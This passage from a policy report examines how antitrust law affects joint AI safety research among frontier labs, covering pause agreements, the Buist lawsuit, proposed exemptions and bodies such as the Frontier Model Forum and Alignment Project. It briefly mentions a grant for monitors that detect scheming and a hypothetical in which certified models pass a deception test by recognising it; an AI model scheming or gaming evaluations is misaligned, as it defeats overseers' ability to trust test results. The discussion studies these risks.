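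European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Regulation 2023/1066 exempts some joint research in advance. Members that compete with one another can hold a combined share of no more than 25 percent of the relevant market. All members must have full access to the final results. They can't agree to limit output or to stop one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields or after the joint work ends. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that joint research works best when members contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities".

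OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would probably have more than 25 percent of the market for AI models. An agreement among all three to pool research would not automatically be illegal, but the companies would have to judge for themselves whether its benefits to consumers justified any harm to competition, and defend that judgement if the European Commission disagreed.

### A shared test suite

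Suppose three labs jointly write a set of tests for deception, publish the method, and each run the tests on their own models. This work fits the American Act's definition of joint research, and each lab is still free to release its models and run further tests. A customer would struggle to show harm, and the labs could argue that common scores increase competition by helping buyers compare products.

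The risk grows if the labs use the suite to keep others out of the market. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against approving a rival's plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The rival sued, a jury found that the steel makers had broken antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity. Large labs could do something similar by persuading customers to require a test that small developers can't afford to run, or one that open-weight models fail for reasons unrelated to safety. The labs could reduce the risk by letting outsiders help write the tests and letting any developer use them cheaply.

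### Unreleased models' scores and release dates

If labs tell one another how their unreleased models scored, that could help other labs recognise a new danger. It is much harder to justify sharing planned release dates, because each lab could use them to decide how hard to compete.

For example, a lab might consider spending $50 million to bring a release forward to March. If its main rival is due to release in April, arriving first will earn the lab an extra $80 million. If the rival isn't due until September, the lab will be first anyway, so releasing early will earn it nothing extra. The lab thinks April is three times as likely as September, so it expects the earlier release to earn an extra $60 million and goes ahead. If the rival had told the lab it was releasing in September, the lab would have saved the $50 million and released later. Customers would have waited longer, even though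 nobody had agreed to a delay.

American courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but they can also treat an exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement. It is especially risky for a few large competitors to exchange future plans. The Act would protect the exchange of dates only if the research reasonably required it, and comparing safety scores normally doesn't require exchanging dates.

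The labs could leave out the release dates and send the scores to a neutral host, which would tell the other labs only that a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. If they had to share more, they could limit it to safety staff who don't plan products and forbid those staff to pass it on. A government agency that needed the release dates could get them from each lab separately.

### An agreement to delay a release

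Labs would take the greatest legal risk by agreeing not to release a certain kind of model until it passes a safety test. Because such an agreement limits output, a court might condemn it without considering the labs' reason for it. The Supreme Court sometimes makes exceptions, as in a 1984 case about televised college football. It applied the rule of reason to a limit on broadcasts because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still struck the limit down. Labs would find it hard to use that argument, since each can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

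Safety may not excuse the agreement even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule against discussing fees with customers until they had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers couldn't ask a court to find competition too dangerous in their industry.

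Under the ruling, a lab could still raise safety by arguing that a common test improves competition because it helps buyers recognise a safe model. It would have much more trouble arguing that people are better off if labs compete less. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI than with engineering, because the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. No lab can be sure of that, and the first to rely on it would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

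The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how the labs arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed several versions of a scheme in which a dangerous test result at one lab leads others to pause work on similar models. The table adapts Felstead's assessment of these versions and of a pause required by law.

| How the pause works | Legal risk | Practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
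| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test holds back another lab's product | All the important labs must accept the auditor |
| Labs promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | The terms that make the promise credible also prove the agreement |
| A law requires labs to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress would have to pass it |

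Alignment researchers usually want a pause agreement that others can verify, with clear triggers and consequences for breaking it, but these features would also help a plaintiff's lawyer make an antitrust case against the labs. The labs can, however, lobby together for a law requiring a pause, because American antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government, even when the companies would profit from what they ask for.

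### The dispute over pacing

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said in mid-2026 that it expected the company to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Karpf, the essay offered a three-part plan for regulating the industry, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

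Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this to airlines' cooperation on safety, Claims Journal reported. Amodei and Lehane may both be right if they had different conversations in mind. Airlines, for example, share lessons from accidents without a waiver but couldn't agree to fly fewer planes.

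Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

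The plaintiffs' complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favourable responses as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. They also cite talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Using such talk as evidence could discourage labs from publicly asking for legal protection, even for harmless projects.

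The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. Competitors can lawfully read each other's announcements and reach similar decisions on their own, and an executive who praises an essay hasn't necessarily promised to do what it recommends. The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, which would be hard if the companies kept releasing better models as quickly as before. No ruling on these questions appears to have been reported by early December.

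### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress had proposed exemptions before Amodei's essay. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wanted to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their models. The Congressional Record contains a version they submitted as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

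In mid-September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said the proposed AI antitrust exemption had become part of the defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured it earlier in the year, before further negotiations. It is unclear whether the exemption survived those negotiations. Two bills on antitrust law and sharing information about frontier-model risks were introduced on 23 July and went to the Senate and House judiciary committees (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026; PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

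Latta's House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have let companies share information and also coordinate strategies to reduce AI security risks through delay. That wording could protect some agreements that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act excludes.

After the essay, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term implies that the companies wanted to protect their lead from newcomers. The FTC's chair was also sceptical.

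### Exemption, guidance or existing law

Supporters of a statutory exemption can point out that only Congress can reliably protect the labs from private lawsuits and state governments as well as federal agencies. Congress did something similar in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Felstead thinks the act may already cover some exchanges between labs but recommends adding an explicit provision for AI. He also suggests changing the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability.

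An exemption could still leave labs uncertain if Congress made it temporary. After a short extension, the cybersecurity law was due to expire on 30 January 2026, and Congress left a longer renewal out of the previous year's defence bill, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Labs would hesitate to build a permanent warning system that depended on a law needing renewal every few months.

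Critics worry that companies would abuse an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse" and want a structure for safety talks instead. Their concern has some precedent, since carmakers and tobacco companies both used joint research programmes in ways that hurt the public. A narrow exemption for exchanging warnings would be easier to defend than a broad one for slowing development, because a lab that receives a warning can still compete as hard as it likes.

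Agency guidance is a more modest option than an exemption from Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI development need special treatment. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance would be useful. Some recommended business review letters, and one asked that the agencies reply promptly. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute if the technology changes. But the agencies can withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024, and it doesn't protect labs from customers who sue.

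One of the experts also objected to letting the agencies weigh safety against lost competition. The agencies have no special expertise in AI safety, and if they accepted safety as an excuse, other industries would soon ask them to accept other social goals. This is a good reason for guidance to describe specific, low-risk projects, such as common tests, rather than offer a general defence for anything companies do for safety.

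The case for relying on existing law is strongest for research. Antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Besides notification and review letters, existing law includes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But the government would have to agree to use it for AI, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing AI development.

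Existing law with clear guidance is probably the best option for research. But guidance can't protect a coordinated pause from private lawsuits. If a pause became necessary, the labs would face less legal risk if Congress required it.

### Whether the law has stopped joint research

There is little evidence that antitrust law has stopped alignment research. Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that it wanted guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, so at least one lab saw a problem. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to public models because they feared scrutiny from regulators, but commercial secrecy would explain that choice equally well.

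Labs already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum under rules designed to comply with antitrust law, and their researchers have published papers together. The best-known lawsuit, *Buist*, concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, and there is no well-known case against labs for sharing a safety test.

Antitrust law may have had more effect than outsiders can see, because projects that lawyers discouraged early would leave little public record. It can also delay projects without stopping them, and delay does the most harm to urgent warnings. Labs could avoid some of that delay by agreeing in advance which kinds of warnings staff can send without a new review.

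Labs could find out without much expense how much antitrust law limits their cooperation. Two of them could notify the antitrust agencies of a joint testing programme that included unreleased models but excluded release dates, and ask for a review letter. If the Justice Department approved and the labs still refused to test each other's unreleased models, the main obstacle would probably be commercial secrecy, which an antitrust exemption would not remove.

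## Who should run a shared research programme

Antitrust law allows labs to do most alignment research together, but somebody has to collect the money, choose the topics and decide who sees the results. The labs already have an industry association and a common fund for outside researchers. The British government runs a grant programme that several labs pay into, and three labs are planning a self-regulator.

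### An industry association

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit with its own director and staff. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. To become a member, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six directors, one from each member. At least four of them work in policy or public affairs.

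The Forum's annual report lists four workstreams, on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and the companies' own risk frameworks. None is devoted to alignment, though the members' confidential exchange of warnings covers models that act on their own. The Forum's best-documented products are standards that rivals have to agree on before they can use them, such as the rules for that exchange and the severity scale for jailbreaks.

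An association like this is cheap to run, and its lawyers can settle the antitrust questions once for everyone. But its directors all work for the companies whose models the research would examine, so they have little reason to start a project that might embarrass several of their employers at once. A member also loses little by not sharing, because it only has to show an intention to contribute when it joins, and sharing after that is voluntary.

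### Industry money for outside researchers

In October 2023 the Forum's founders and several philanthropic funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed it at first.

The AI Safety Fund invited a first group of researchers to apply for grants to work on evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), the results would be public, and the money could only go to research on deployed models. The restriction to deployed models made the grants easy for labs to accept, since nobody would ask to see an unreleased system. It also ruled out research on models that labs use only internally, where outside scrutiny is weakest.

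In December 2025 the fund announced a second round, with more than $5 million for 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them all. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming from a model's outputs alone. The University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI are studying groups of AI agents, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. Most of the other grants are for measuring biological and cyber risks. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, and in the year or so before it named the winners, a lab could have replaced the model a researcher had planned to study.

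Part of the delay may have come from a change of manager. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. Nothing suggests that the Forum has steered grants away from awkward subjects. But the labs' money used to reach researchers through an independent administrator, and now the labs' own association manages it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Somebody has to decide which bottlenecks are urgent, and the Council for Tobacco Research showed how much harm a funder can do just by choosing topics.

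The $10 million fund is tiny by the labs' standards. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, and at that rate it would spend the whole fund in six and a half hours. Most of OpenAI's spending went on making models more capable, so its safety budget would be a fairer comparison, but it doesn't publish one. If safety took only 1 percent of its research spending, that would still be $134 million a year.

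A small fund can pay for good work, especially on questions that need ideas more than computing power, but it can't replace the labs' own research. Its existence is also weak evidence that the labs are willing to pool anything expensive.

### A government host

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing time. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and that total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also named the first 60 projects, in eight countries. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The government planned to open a second round that summer.

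The programme was therefore already more than twice as large as the AI Safety Fund, and it is specifically about alignment. UK AISI wrote the research agenda and has outside scientific advisers. The agenda includes fields that labs rarely hire from, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. The institute knows the subject well. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed training models through debate while at OpenAI, became its chief scientist.

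A lab that pays into the Alignment Project gives up control over which projects get funded, but it reveals nothing about its models. Early theory passes all three tests easily because no lab could sell it soon, every lab could use it, and a mathematician can do it without seeing a frontier model. But a government grant doesn't entitle a university group to look inside Claude or GPT, so the project suits early theory better than research on how the newest models behave.

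Governments also change their priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Alignment work continued, since the Alignment Project began after that change, but a later minister could end it. The institute also relies on the labs' goodwill to test their models, so it has some reason to avoid offending them.

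### A self-regulator

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI models before their release. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund to oversee their own trade.

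The Trump administration considered a similar watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly criticised new AI rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

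The three labs now plan to go ahead without government oversight. They provisionally call the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify independent auditors. The working group has not settled whether it should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group think it has too few resources. 李 lists several possible leaders, including the former White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

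FINRA has powers that the labs' Standards Authority would lack. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, which can fine a member or bar it from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. No law would make an AI company join the Standards Authority, and the labs have not explained how it would enforce anything (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

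The labs do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a two-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, to have an internal team check those controls and an outside auditor assess them, and to have independent directors oversee the whole process. They also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also raised the idea of a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

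Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

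Each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that reports serious faults may lose a client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent organisation accredit and fund evaluators. If the Standards Authority certified auditors instead, three of the auditors' biggest potential customers would decide who qualified. The labs could reduce that conflict of interest by paying into a common pool and letting an outsider assign an auditor to each company.

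### The arrangements side by side

The accord is a set of promises and has no research programme, so the comparison below leaves it out.

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member companies | Four of those companies and several philanthropic funders | Governments, philanthropic funders and companies | Probably the labs, for the most part |
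| Who sets the agenda | A board with one director from each member | The Forum, since 2025 | UK AISI, with scientific advisers | So far, a working group from the three founders |
| Who owns the results | The Forum publishes guidance, and members keep warnings confidential | Grantees, who make their findings public | Normally the grant holders | Undecided |
| Who may join | Frontier developers with a safety record | Any company could give money, and outside researchers apply for grants | Funders join by agreement, and researchers from many countries apply for grants | Undecided |
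| What happens to a company that contributes nothing | Very little, because sharing is voluntary | Nothing, and it can still read the results | Nothing, and it can still read the results | Unclear, because the labs have not set out any penalties |

All four are weak on the last point, so a company can benefit from the research while its rivals pay for it. The Forum lists its four founding companies as backers of the AI Safety Fund, but not Amazon or Meta, although each now has a director on the board of the organisation that manages the money.

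SEMATECH rewarded paying members with early access to new equipment. An alignment programme can't use quite the same incentive, because withholding a safety result from a lab that hasn't paid leaves that lab's model more dangerous to everyone. It could instead take away the lab's vote and right to nominate topics, and publish what each company gave. The fee could be a share of research spending with no minimum, since SEMATECH's minimum kept small companies away. At 0.1 percent, OpenAI would have owed about $13 million for 2025, more than its share of any pooled fund so far and probably more than the whole AI Safety Fund.

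### Setting standards and doing research

A standard is a decision that companies agree to follow for a while, so it needs wide support, precise wording and enough stability for them to plan around it. Researchers, however, need to be free to show that a recent decision was wrong.

Suppose the Standards Authority adopts a test for deception and certifies ten models that pass. One of its researchers then finds that six of them behaved well because they recognised the test. Publishing the finding would undermine certificates that the Authority's funders were using to reassure customers, so the Authority would have a reason to hesitate that a university group funded from elsewhere would not.

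There is a case for having the same body set safety standards and run the research. Writing a good test requires experiments, and people who run tests every week are the first to notice the tests' faults. SEMATECH managed both an industry timetable and a large research programme. But chipmakers soon found out when a new machine didn't work, because their production suffered, whereas a bad safety standard might go unnoticed until there was an accident.

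American air pollution research shows one way to separate research from its funders and from rule-making. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each paid roughly half of the core budget of the Health Effects Institute, which studies how pollution affects people. The agency writes the rules, while the institute stays out of policy and has independent scientists choose its studies. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early death. Industry had questioned the findings, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. This is only one example, but it shows that carmakers could fund research for decades without controlling a result that went against their interests.

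The Forum and the Standards Authority are better suited to agreeing on definitions, thresholds and reporting rules. They could pay for research as long as someone else chose it. The Alignment Project comes closest to that arrangement, but it would need multi-year funding and access to the labs' models to take on much more than theory.

### Who gets left out

On 13 September 2026 Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them and whose interests they would protect. Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported that he does not want a few Silicon Valley companies in charge of making AI safe. Cohere competes with those companies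 and has a commercial reason to object, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

A common standard can hurt small companies even if nobody intends it to. If a certified audit cost $2 million per model, auditing one model would take 0.02 percent of revenue at a lab with sales of $10 billion and 10 percent at a lab with sales of $20 million. A standard might also require companies to monitor how customers use a model or to withdraw it after an incident, and developers of open-weight models can't do either once people have downloaded the weights. Some of those requirements may be justified, because open release carries risks that a company can't undo. But labs that sell access to closed models would profit from the requirements, so they should not be the only ones deciding whether to adopt them.

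The labs answer that other organisations can join and that the rules are meant for the most powerful models. In its launch announcement, as published by Anthropic, the Forum welcomed other organisations, and Amazon and Meta joined. Under the current plan for the Standards Authority, Meta and many open-weight developers would be exempt from the first round of assessments and come under its standards only if their models became capable enough.

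This addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about power. The Forum admits only companies that develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes most small companies. An open-weight developer that is exempt today could reach the threshold next year, after its competitors have already written the rules. A person who had worked with the Forum raised a different doubt, telling The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

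### The Partnership on AI

An earlier organisation, the Partnership on AI, divided its board equally between companies and people from outside industry. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practice and discuss AI's effects on society, and Apple joined soon afterwards. Before long, more than half of the partnership's members were nonprofits, including universities and human rights groups.

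Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. The two also disagreed about facial recognition, because Access Now wanted to ban uses that allow mass surveillance.

One resignation doesn't prove that the Partnership failed. Many other nonprofits stayed, and the Partnership went on to publish guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models. It also helped launch a public database of AI incidents. But Access Now's complaint was about influence, and giving nonprofits more seats would not have fixed that. The companies could listen to the outside members and then build whatever they liked, because nothing the companies needed depended on those members' agreement.

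### Rules for a joint programme

Patents are the easiest issue to settle in advance. Everyone who uses a result should get a free licence to any patent it depends on, and members should disclose patents and applications before they vote on a standard. The courts' treatment of Rambus is good evidence that a vague disclosure policy is hard to enforce. The evidence on ownership is less conclusive. Japanese firms seem to have delayed patents that they would have had to hand over, while the drug companies behind the SNP Consortium avoided the problem by leaving members no patents to divide. In AI, the licence should also cover code and test data.

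Researchers should be able to publish without the funders' consent. A lab could see a paper 30 days early and ask for a short delay to repair a vulnerability, but it should not have the veto over publication that the 1955 agreement gave each American carmaker. The tobacco companies let their grantees publish but still kept research away from the question that mattered, so a joint programme should also report which topics it turned down. The AI Safety Fund rejected about nine in ten proposals in its second round, probably for good reasons, but outsiders can't check whether the rejected proposals had anything in common.

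The comparison between MCC and SEMATECH favours staffing the programme with a permanent core team plus researchers on loan from every member. MCC hired mostly from outside its member companies and struggled to get them to use its work, whereas more than half of SEMATECH's technical staff came from its members. Two consortia are a small sample, but the lesson agrees with the research on absorptive capacity. Labs' safety teams are small, so each lab might lend two or three people for a year. These researchers should have no say over grants to study their employer's models.

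Outsiders need control over something the labs want. They could hold a majority on the committee that chooses projects and spends the money, while the labs only advise on what is technically useful. FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones, and the Health Effects Institute doesn't let its sponsors take part in selecting studies. The Partnership on AI had outside directors but no comparable power over its members' behaviour. Smaller developers and open-weight developers should have a vote on any standard that could later apply to them. None of these examples isolates the effect of outside seats, so the recommendation to give outsiders control rests partly on judgement.

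A programme should also expect members to leave. SEMATECH lost three when it changed direction, and it survived because the others kept paying. A large funder can influence a programme by hinting that it might leave, and OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total in February 2026. Labs should pay several years' funding in advance and give a year's notice before they withdraw. A lab that leaves should keep the results it has and continue to receive urgent safety warnings, since its models can still harm other people. The agreement should also name a second independent administrator from the start, so that if the first closes, as the Meridian Institute did, the money doesn't pass to the labs' own association.
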